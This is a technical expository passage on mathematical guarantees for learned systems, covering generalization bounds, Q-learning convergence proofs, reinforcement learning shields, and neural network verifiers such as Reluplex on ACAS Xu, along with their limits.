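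Suppose each answer scores between 0 and 1 and the model answers each of $m$ training tasks many times. The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an average score on new tasks of approximately

$$\text{measured score} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

or better. With 10,000 tasks, $\delta = 0.05$ and a change of 100 bits, the guaranteed score is about 6.4 percentage points below the measured one. On average, Zhu and colleagues' students were 14,796 times more compressible than their teachers. A change 14,796 times as long would put the guaranteed score more than 700 points below the measured one, which guarantees nothing. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary training reached. The bounds were 9 to 51 per cent above the accuracy of the original models and within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy of the trained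 ones.

These are good figures for a bound of this type, but only the theorem exists before training. The engineer learns $C$ and the measured score afterwards, when it is simpler to test the model on fresh tasks. As Zhu and colleagues point out for tasks from a new source, the penalty for the model's size disappears if nobody used the test tasks to choose the model. With 10,000 fresh tasks, the guaranteed score is only about 1.2 points below the measured one. The bound is therefore most useful when no tasks can be set aside for testing. It also requires an environment that does not change, so it does not cover models that use live online tools.

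For predicting ordinary text, the bounds are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a different measure of a model's size and gives results in bits of prediction loss, where lower is better. GPT-2 Small had a measured loss of 7.37 bits, much better than the 15.62 that random guessing would score. With a calibration sample of 200,000, the bound was 14.84, which guarantees only that the model does slightly better than chance. With a sample of 32,000, the bound was 20.11, which is vacuous because random guessing would score lower. For the larger Gemma-2B, the measured loss was 6.43, the better bound was 13.60, and random guessing would score 17.97.

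### Does assuming independent data beg the question?

All of these bounds assume that the examples are independent draws from one source. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026) argues that this assumption can make the guarantee circular. Kim and Kang accept a derivation as proper only if it starts from axioms, definitions and recorded data. No finite record implies that all data, including future data, come independently from one source, so anyone who relies on the assumption has to add it as an extra axiom.

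Kim and Kang's charge of circularity concerns a machine that tries to learn a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. To measure its error, the machine would have to know on which days its forecast equals the true probability. It cannot tell this from the weather, since rain is compatible with both a 30 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance. The proof gets around this by assuming that all the days have the same probability. Kim and Kang conclude that it assumes something about the quantity it is supposed to establish. They accept that the derivation is logically valid and that PAC theory is very useful in practice.

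The argument does not affect the lift, because its component has to learn whether a door is open, and a person can look at the door and count the mistakes. Even for probabilities, the word "circular" seems too strong. Suppose somebody tosses a bent coin 10,000 times, assumes that the tosses are independent with the same unknown chance of heads, and gets 7,000 heads. With 95 per cent confidence, that chance is between 0.686 and 0.714. If there had been 3,000 heads, the same assumption would have led to an interval around 0.3. The assumption implies that the coin has a single chance of heads, but the data are needed to estimate it. Kim and Kang anticipate this objection and argue that the bound can be derived whatever the record contains, so the proof does not depend on the record. This is true of the general theorem, but using it to get an interval around 0.7 requires the count of 7,000 heads.

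Kim and Kang are right that the independence of the examples remains an unproved assumption, and in practice it is often false. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 1,850 in 74 seconds, perhaps during a single opening of the doors. If an engineer enters 1,850 into the formula as if these were independent examples, the resulting guarantee will be worthless, even though the theorem is correct. Kim and Kang also note that the text used to train real language models is not an independent sample. The assumption belongs to the trusted base, along with the claim that the robot's wheels do not slip, and somebody has to check how the data were collected.

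Their own standard is hard to meet. Their main example of proper learning is learning the probability of a sentence in an "ideal corpus" of everything people have said or written up to a certain time. A machine with the whole corpus could find this probability by counting. They acknowledge that this result does not cover a sentence nobody has used before, though guarantees about learning are usually meant to cover new inputs.

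### Where Q-learning ends up

Another kind of theorem describes what a learning procedure will eventually arrive at. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Q-learning, a classic method from 1989, keeps a table with one number $q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates the total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, with each later step counting for less by a factor $\gamma < 1$. When the system receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the entry:

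$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha_t\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} q(s',b) - q(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The new evidence suggests a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. With a step size $\alpha_t$ of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.35.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that the table converges to the correct values $q_*$ with probability 1. The theorem has these conditions:

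- There are finitely many states and actions.
- A fixed policy, which may be random, chooses the actions during learning.
- Under this policy, the system can get from every state-action pair to every other, and it does not return to a pair only at multiples of some fixed period.
- The step size at time $t$ is $1/(t+2)^{\nu}$, with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1.

Mathematicians had known results of this kind for decades, but the proofs are easy to get wrong. Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed 2012 paper with a major result that, judging by its erratum, was entirely wrong, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a serious gap in the first. The Lean proof has about 10,000 lines. Earlier machine-checked work such as *CertRL* (2020), in the proof assistant Coq, covered methods that calculate the best policy from a known model of the environment and so do not have to learn from random experience.

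This theorem comes closer to a proof from the design than the sample-size bounds do. The surroundings and the rewards determine $q_*$, so an engineer could in principle calculate it beforehand and check whether the resulting behaviour has the desired property. But the theorem sets no time limit on convergence, so the table may be wrong at any particular time. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, while most systems change how they act as they learn. The agent in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 and explores with a probability of 5 per cent. The theorem covers neither the constant step size nor a policy that follows the changing table. Zhang expects that proofs for changing policies will need major changes to the method. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that use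 a network in place of the table.

The conditions require the battery robot to keep returning to every pair, including "one unit of charge, two cells from home, move outward". For the theorem to guarantee that it learns running flat is bad, the robot has to run flat again and again, with somebody carrying it back to the charger each time. The rewards also affect what it learns. If a delivery earns 10 points and running flat loses 5, the best policy may well include running flat.

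### Properties that every choice of weights has

An engineer can guarantee a required property before training by choosing a network that has it under every setting of the weights. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places such networks at one end of a range and networks trained without any stated requirement, which somebody has to check from outside, at the other. Methods in between add a penalty for violating the requirement to the training objective, which usually makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out.

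Take a network that estimates a car's stopping distance from its speed $x$ and other inputs $z$, such as the slope of the road. The estimate must never fall as the speed rises. A network with one hidden layer calculates

$$f(x,z) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j x + u_j \cdot z + b_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \max(0,t).$$

The engineer requires $w_j \geq 0$ and $v_j \geq 0$ for every $j$ and leaves the other weights free. Let $x \leq x'$. Since $w_j \geq 0$, the expression inside each $\sigma$ is at least as large for $x'$ as for $x$. Since $\sigma$ never decreases, each of its outputs is also at least as large. Multiplying each output by $v_j \geq 0$ and adding the results preserves the inequality, so $f(x,z) \leq f(x',z)$ for every $z$.

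The proof does not use the training data. The engineer can enforce the condition by training a number $p_j$ and setting $w_j = p_j^2$, which is never negative, and doing the same for $v_j$. The property still holds under ordinary rounding if the computer always adds the terms in the same sequence, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

This guarantee limits what the network can learn. With this $\sigma$, the estimate can only rise at a steady or increasing rate as the speed goes up. Real stopping distances behave this way, but the charge of a battery on its charger rises quickly and then levels off, so a network estimating it would need a different $\sigma$. The property alone is also weak, because a network with all weights zero and $c = 0$ satisfies it while estimating a stopping distance of 0 metres at every speed.

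A bound on sensitivity can be proved in a similar way. Suppose that, for each unit in every layer, the absolute values of the incoming weights add up to at most 1. If no input to a layer changes by more than $r$, then no weighted sum changes by more than $r$, and $\sigma$ never enlarges a difference. By induction over the layers, no output of the network changes by more than $r$. Suppose the pixels of the lift's camera range from 0 to 1, and the network reports an open door when its score is above 0.5. If a picture scores 0.53, changing every pixel by up to 0.02 cannot alter the answer. But the same restriction limits the network's response to faint evidence. If the lift is so dark that pictures of open and closed doors differ by at most 0.02 in any pixel, their scores also differ by at most 0.02.

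For a language model, the engineer can restrict the output directly. Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that give zero probability to any output that violates a constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language. A bank could use such a layer to ensure that every payment order its model writes has an account number with the right number of digits. The layer could not ensure that the account belongs to the right customer, because it has no information about that.

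### A guard around the learned controller

Such a layer is still part of the network. A *guard*, which researchers often call a shield, is a separate component that checks each action before the system carries it out. The corridor robot's original rule can serve as a guard if a trained network now makes the requests. It allows "outward" only if $b \geq d+2$ and "wait" only if $b \geq d+1$, and otherwise sends the robot home to recharge.

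The earlier proof that $b \geq d$ always holds allowed any sequence of requests, so it applies whether a person or a network makes them. Every step of the guarded robot is still one of the four cases in the proof, so the robot never runs flat away from the charger. This holds from the first step of training, when the network's requests are close to random, and after every retraining. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) makes the same point about shields in general, that engineers can choose the learning procedure freely because the shield is outside it.

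The guard also removes the awkward consequence of the Q-learning theorem. With a capacity of 10 units, the guarded robot can reach only the 36 states that the model checker found. With three possible requests in each state, there are 108 state-request pairs. From each of these states the robot can go home and recharge, and from there it can reach all the others. If a fixed policy gives every request a nonzero probability in every state, the theorem's conditions on the pairs hold. With the right step sizes, the table then converges to the best behaviour the guard permits, and the robot never runs flat while learning.

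A guard needs a safe action in every state it allows the system to reach. For the robot, this action is the step home, which is always possible when $b \geq d$. A guard that only blocked steps leading straight to an empty battery would let the robot wait five cells from home until it had one unit left, and then every action would empty the battery.

When the surroundings are partly random, no action may be completely safe, and the shield has to limit the probability of failure. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the system a risk budget. Suppose the robot's remaining budget is a 1 per cent risk of running flat. Going home carries no risk, but moving outward carries a 4 per cent risk even if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield then lets the network choose "outward" with a probability of at most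 one quarter, since $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. If the robot goes outward, its budget for the rest of the journey becomes 4 per cent, and if it goes home, the budget becomes zero.

Calculating such risks requires a model of how the surroundings respond. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that most earlier shields assumed such a model was available, although it rarely is. Suppose an engineer tests the robot for 100 steps and the wheels never slip. The obvious estimate of the slip rate is zero, but the test is also compatible with a rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, a robot five cells from home with five units of charge has a 14 per cent chance of not getting back, and a shield that relied on the estimate of zero would allow it to be there. In the researchers' experiments, shields built on single estimates could violate the safety requirement. Their method instead uses a range that contains the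 true rate with high confidence, and assumes the worst value in it. They prove that, given the range, the shield permits exactly the policies that meet the requirement in the worst case. The guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the range, and the shield is no stricter than the data require.

### What shields achieve in experiments

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without shields in small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 point if it slips into lava. The researchers used shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and averaged five training runs per setting. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and slipped into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout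 training.

In another grid world, an opponent chases the agent. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the opponent might make any move. The unshielded agent never learned to escape effectively, and its reward stayed low. The researchers think the shield helped partly because the agent could learn its task without first learning to avoid capture. So a shield can improve performance, at least where mistakes are serious and hard to learn from.

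These worlds are tiny compared with a street. The six test environments in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) have between 81 and about 100,000 states, with permitted risks between 0.1 and 5 per cent. A shield that computes the risk of every state runs into the same state explosion as a model checker. To reduce the work, its designers can leave out anything that doesn't affect the safety property. The robot's guard, for example, needs only $b$ and $d$, even if the network uses many other inputs.

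### The price of a guard

The robot's guard relies on the accuracy of the battery gauge. An engineer who knows that the gauge never overstates the charge by more than 2 units can add 2 to both thresholds, and the proof is valid again. With 10 units of charge and a gauge that happens to read correctly, the robot then travels at most four cells away from the charger instead of five.

The model of the surroundings also restricts what the robot can do. A guard that allows for slipping wheels shortens the robot's range even when the floor is dry. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns a model as it goes, and the shield relies on that model. The researchers compared this shield with an "oracle" shield given the true model, and expected the oracle to do best.

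*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded and unshielded systems that learned only from recorded experience. In the tests, unsafe states had negative rewards and all other states had rewards of zero or more. With small datasets, the shielded systems settled on cautious behaviour that earned little more than zero, but they still did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of cases. In one set of randomly generated environments, many actions carried some risk of leading to a trap, and there may have been no completely safe policy for a shield to enforce.

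A guard is most convincing when it does not depend on the learned component for its measurements. Delseny and colleagues recommend that developers add an independent safeguard to catch a model's mistakes when its error rate is far above the acceptable risk. The lift manufacturer can do this easily by keeping the old door sensor next to the new camera and letting the motor start only if the sensor also reads "closed". A car has no such sensor for pedestrians. Its guard can keep the car at a distance from anything the radar detects, but it needs a trained network to treat a child differently from a plastic bag.

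## Checking a trained network over a whole set of inputs

Nobody can write the rule for recognising a pedestrian in advance, so the engineer has to train a network for it. But once training has fixed the weights, the network is an explicit mathematical function, and a program called a *network verifier* can examine it. The engineer gives the verifier the network $f$, a region $R$ of inputs and a set $B$ of forbidden outputs. The verifier then has to decide whether

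$$\exists x \in R:\ f(x) \in B.$$

If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

### Splitting the network into cases

Most verifiers are designed mainly for networks of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and returns

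$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The unit is active if $z$ is positive, in which case it passes $z$ on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0.

Suppose we want to prove that a network with two such units, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, satisfies $y \leq 1.5$ for every $x$ from −1 to 1. The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates a range for each number in turn. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each unit returns something between 0 and 1, and the sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because interval arithmetic adds the two units' maxima, even though the first unit reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$.

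Splitting the region at $x = 0$ solves the problem. For $x \geq 0$ the second unit returns 0, so $y = x \leq 1$. For $x \leq 0$ the first unit returns 0, so $y = -x \leq 1$. The two halves cover the whole region, which completes the proof.

A *complete search* checks every combination of active and inactive units. For each combination, the network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce that combination satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, can determine whether any of these inputs leads to a forbidden output.

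Bollig gives a network whose weights are hard to interpret by eye:

$$\begin{aligned} f(x_1,x_2) = 0.07 &+ 0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2)\\ &+ 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2)\\ &+ 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2). \end{aligned}$$

It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to return roughly the larger input. Suppose an engineer claims that its output is always within 0.1 of the larger input when both are between 0 and 10. The first unit's sum is never negative there, so only the other two units need splitting:

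- If $x_2 \geq x_1$, the second unit is active and the third is not. The output is $0.07 - 0.0048x_1 + 0.9972x_2$, which is within 0.07 of $x_2$.
- If $x_1 \geq x_2$ and both are active, the output is $0.07 + 0.9943x_1 - 0.0019x_2$, which is within 0.07 of $x_1$.
- If $x_2$ is less than about 9 per cent of $x_1$, the third unit is active and the second is not. The output is $0.07 + 1.0783x_1 - 0.9511x_2$.

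In the last case, the inputs 10 and 0 give 10.853, so the claim is false. The three sample outputs did not show this because none of their inputs were in that part of the region.

With $n$ undecided units, there are up to $2^n$ combinations. For $n = 300$ that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than $10^{73}$ years. Many combinations never occur for any input, but the verifier has to determine which ones.

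### Tighter bounds and fewer cases

Verifiers reduce the number of cases by calculating better bounds. Suppose a unit's sum $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. The unit's output then lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \ \leq\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \leq\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. *Linear bound propagation* carries such lines through the network layer by layer, so it keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. In the first example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \leq (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \leq (1-x)/2$. When we add these, $x$ cancels and we get $y \leq 1$ without any splitting.

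The lines are not always tight enough. The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ rises to 0.5 and then levels off. To prove that $y \leq 0.6$ for $x$ from −1 to 1, we can use the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second:

$$y \leq \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha\,(x - 0.5).$$

The best choice is $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives $y \leq 0.75$. This is still too weak, so the verifier splits on the first unit. For $x \leq 0$ both units return 0. For $x \geq 0$ the first unit returns $x$, and the lower line with $\alpha = 1$ gives $y \leq x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. This completes the proof without a split on the second unit.

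*Branch-and-bound* applies this procedure to larger networks:

1. Calculate bounds for the region. If they exclude every forbidden output, the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, for instance by adjusting an input step by step towards a forbidden output.
3. If this search fails too, split the region or an undecided unit in two, and repeat the procedure for each part.

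*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes thirteen verifiers, many of which combine bounds and splitting in this way. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts slopes such as $\alpha$ automatically to get the tightest bound, and runs on graphics processors. A verifier that keeps splitting units eventually settles all of them, so with exact arithmetic and unlimited time it would always reach the right answer. But the number of cases can grow exponentially.

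### A logic puzzle inside a network

There is reason to expect such growth for some networks, whatever the method, because Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verifier's question is *NP-complete*. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if every other question in NP can also be translated into it. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

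The first half of the proof is short, because a counterexample is a witness and one run of the network checks it. For the second half, Katz and colleagues translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not $c$" as $1 - c$. For a clause with the three parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, it computes

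$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

If all three parts are 0, the result is 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. The network adds up the results for all $m$ clauses. Its output can reach $m$ only if some choice makes every clause true, so a verifier that can determine whether the output $m$ is possible also solves the puzzle.

This assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can also be any number in between. Katz and colleagues add units meant to exclude those values, but the printed construction allows an input of 0.5. We can fix this by also requiring $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) = 0$ for each input $x$ between 0 and 1, which leaves only 0 and 1 possible. The theorem is therefore still correct.

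NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. A verifier may do much better in practice, because engineers don't train networks to encode logic puzzles and can choose a small region of inputs to check.

### Advice for avoiding another aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested this kind of check on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included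 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot rule out a wrong answer at an input that was not simulated.

The verifier Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match the function. For example, the input may be 0 while the output is 0.5, although a ReLU would output 0. Reluplex corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

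These are some of the results, with the total computing time for each row:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
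| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the new advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | false for 1 network | 11 hours |

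The 35 networks that violated the second property strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was wrong and the networks did not need repair. The counterexample in the last row did reveal a fault, because the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

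The proofs cover the advice the networks give, but they do not establish that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on that question.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verifiers. In 2017 some of the questions took hours or days, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The whole competition had 3,618 questions about 553 networks, with time limits from 20 seconds to about an hour. A correct answer scored 10 points, no answer scored 0, and a wrong answer lost 150.

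The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. For the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, the verification questions started with changes to a single pixel. The vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, had only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible, and they classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

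Many questions were about robustness to small changes in the input. Others were about whether a network's estimate of a machine part's remaining life always moves in the right direction when a measurement changes, whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, or whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within physical limits.

Kaulen, one of the organisers, measured how often the winning verifier reaches an answer on difficult networks. He trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them provably robust, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled about 95 per cent of the 60,000 questions. The other 2,994 ran out of time, taking about 35 days of computing in total. The share left unanswered varied from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent between networks. An answer can also show that a network is not robust. One classifier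 was right on 83.5 per cent of images, but the verifier could prove that it stayed right under small changes for only 66 per cent.

### A dose that is always low enough

A verifier checks a single use of a network, whereas a patient receives many doses of a drug, and each dose adds to what remains of the earlier ones. Some tools track a network and its surroundings together over time, but their approximations get worse at every step, so they cover only a limited period. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by combining a network verifier with a proof by induction.

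Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and too much of it can damage the kidneys. A network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, was trained to choose a dose every 12 hours. Its inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$.

In their model of the body, the effect of a dose rises to a peak and then declines. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as $kD$ for a dose $D$, where $k$ depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on a measure of volume. If $f(c)$ is the dose that the network chooses at concentration $c$, the condition to verify is

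$$c + k f(c) \leq C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}.$$

Suppose the concentration limit is 20 units and every 100 milligrams raises the peak by 2 units. At a concentration of 14, the network may give at most 300 milligrams. This condition is linear in the network's input and output, so the verifier Marabou can check it for all permitted temperatures, blood counts, ages and weights.

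The induction covers any number of doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the next dose, when it is $c$. The doses are far enough apart that all the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so their combined concentration can only decline from $c$. The new dose adds at most $k f(c)$, so the total is at most $c + k f(c)$, which the verified condition keeps within the limit. The researchers wrote this argument in the proof assistant Rocq. A language called Vehicle translates a single specification into both queries for Marabou and an assumption for Rocq, which helps ensure that the two halves of the proof concern the same property.

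Rocq, however, accepts Marabou's result about the network as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole proof, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. Marabou also could not handle the exact form of the condition. At the limit, the only safe dose is zero, so the researchers required the network to choose a negligible dose whenever the concentration is above 99 per cent of the limit, and counted that dose as zero.

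The theorem has a gap for patients who already have vancomycin in the blood. The starting concentration determines the first dose, but the paper's total, which is proved to stay within the limit, includes only the doses given afterwards. The total is therefore too low for these patients. The same induction should work with the starting amount added, since that amount also declines.

The model's fit to real patients is less certain. It describes a drug taken by mouth, but doctors normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model also keeps $k$ fixed for each patient. If the drug damages the kidneys, they clear it more slowly, and its level after each dose peaks higher than the proof assumes.

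The property does not require the network to cure the infection, so a network that always chose a negligible dose would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they aimed to demonstrate the method.

### A small verified part on a large model

Robots increasingly use large pretrained models that take in camera images and instructions in ordinary language. These models are far too big for a network verifier. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore leaves the large model unverified and lets a very small network choose the action.

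The large model turns the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, receives this list and readings from simple safety sensors, such as a laser scanner that measures distances in eleven directions. It then chooses an action such as "forward" or "turn left". A safety property forbids certain actions for certain sensor readings, for example going forward when there is an obstacle just ahead. The verifier has to prove that the small network obeys the property for every possible list from the large model, so a proven property holds even if the list completely misrepresents the scene.

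Training did not make the small network safe everywhere. The verifier therefore divides its input domain into a certified part and a remainder. In the certified part, the robot carries out the network's action unchanged. In the remainder, a guard checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. These were the results in simulation:

| Task | Certified part | Verification time | Success without and with guard | Violations without and with guard |
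|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a disc to a target | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom large model | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf large model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |

The guard prevented every violation in these tests. It usually had little effect on the success rate, but with the off-the-shelf model the rate fell by about 12 percentage points, even though the guard replaced only about 1 per cent of the actions.

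"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in the ACAS Xu proofs. The verifier draws random samples, with a target of 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified part is unsafe. That percentage is measured by volume, and the robot does not visit all parts of the input domain equally often. Readings from a narrow corridor may take up a tiny fraction of the volume, but a robot that works in a corridor produces them constantly. Corsi and colleagues allow for this in their theorem, whose limit on the violation rate increases with the share of time the robot can spend in any one small region.

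They also tested a version of the indoor system on a real robot and certified 77.1 per cent of the domain, at a lower confidence of 97.6 per cent. The robot never collided in 18 runs with the guard, but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs either way. The 18 collision-free runs are encouraging, but by the $3/n$ rule they are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 17 per cent.

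The approach works for dangers that a simple sensor can measure, but not for those that only the large model can recognise. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. To follow that rule, the robot has to recognise the glass.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Verifiers usually model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round. For example, suppose a network adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the output is 1. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of this size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 and the output is 0. A proof that the output is always at least 1 would hold for the mathematical network but not for the program. In trained networks the differences are usually much smaller, but they matter when two scores are almost equal.

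The verifier also rounds its calculations. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error was above one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that these checks and corrections increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them. Some newer tools account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, produces results that remain valid for rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

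Rounding also caused trouble for the competition's judges. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the question's constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another offered a counterexample to it, and both could count as right. In 2026 a counterexample had to lie exactly inside the input region. If its output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the judges did not count the counterexample against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in a case very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

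Like a proof checker, a verifier can contain bugs. If it wrongly reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on that input and see the mistake. A wrong claim that a property holds is harder to detect, because for most questions nobody knows the right answer. The competition therefore includes questions with known answers. One set consists of 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT puzzles, translated into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. Another set contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them.

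Such tests are useful because the tools reach their results in very different ways. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after only sampling the network's outputs, and its developer calls these answers unsound. The runner-up, vibecheck, is a verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its good score on the test questions does not prove that it is sound.

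### Proofs that cover too little

Even a correct proof applies only within its region, which is often tiny. One set of competition questions concerns a robot that recognises objects in a room while its camera moves slightly. The movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot driving across the room would leave this region almost immediately.

It is hard even to tell what the region contains when the inputs are sentences. Another set of questions concerns small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated variations of a sentence and defined the region as the smallest box containing all their lists. If a user phrases the question in a way that is not among these variations, its list may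 lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

The most common property, local robustness, also has little to do with whether the network's answers are correct. A network is locally robust at an input $x$ if it gives the same answer for every input whose numbers all differ from those of $x$ by at most $\delta$. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network at five inputs, with five values of $\delta$. At one of these inputs, the network was robust for $\delta = 0.025$ but not for 0.05. Each result covers only the inputs close to the one checked, so the next input needs a new check. Katz and colleagues could prove a version for all inputs at once only for small networks, because that proof requires comparing two copies of the network over the whole domain.

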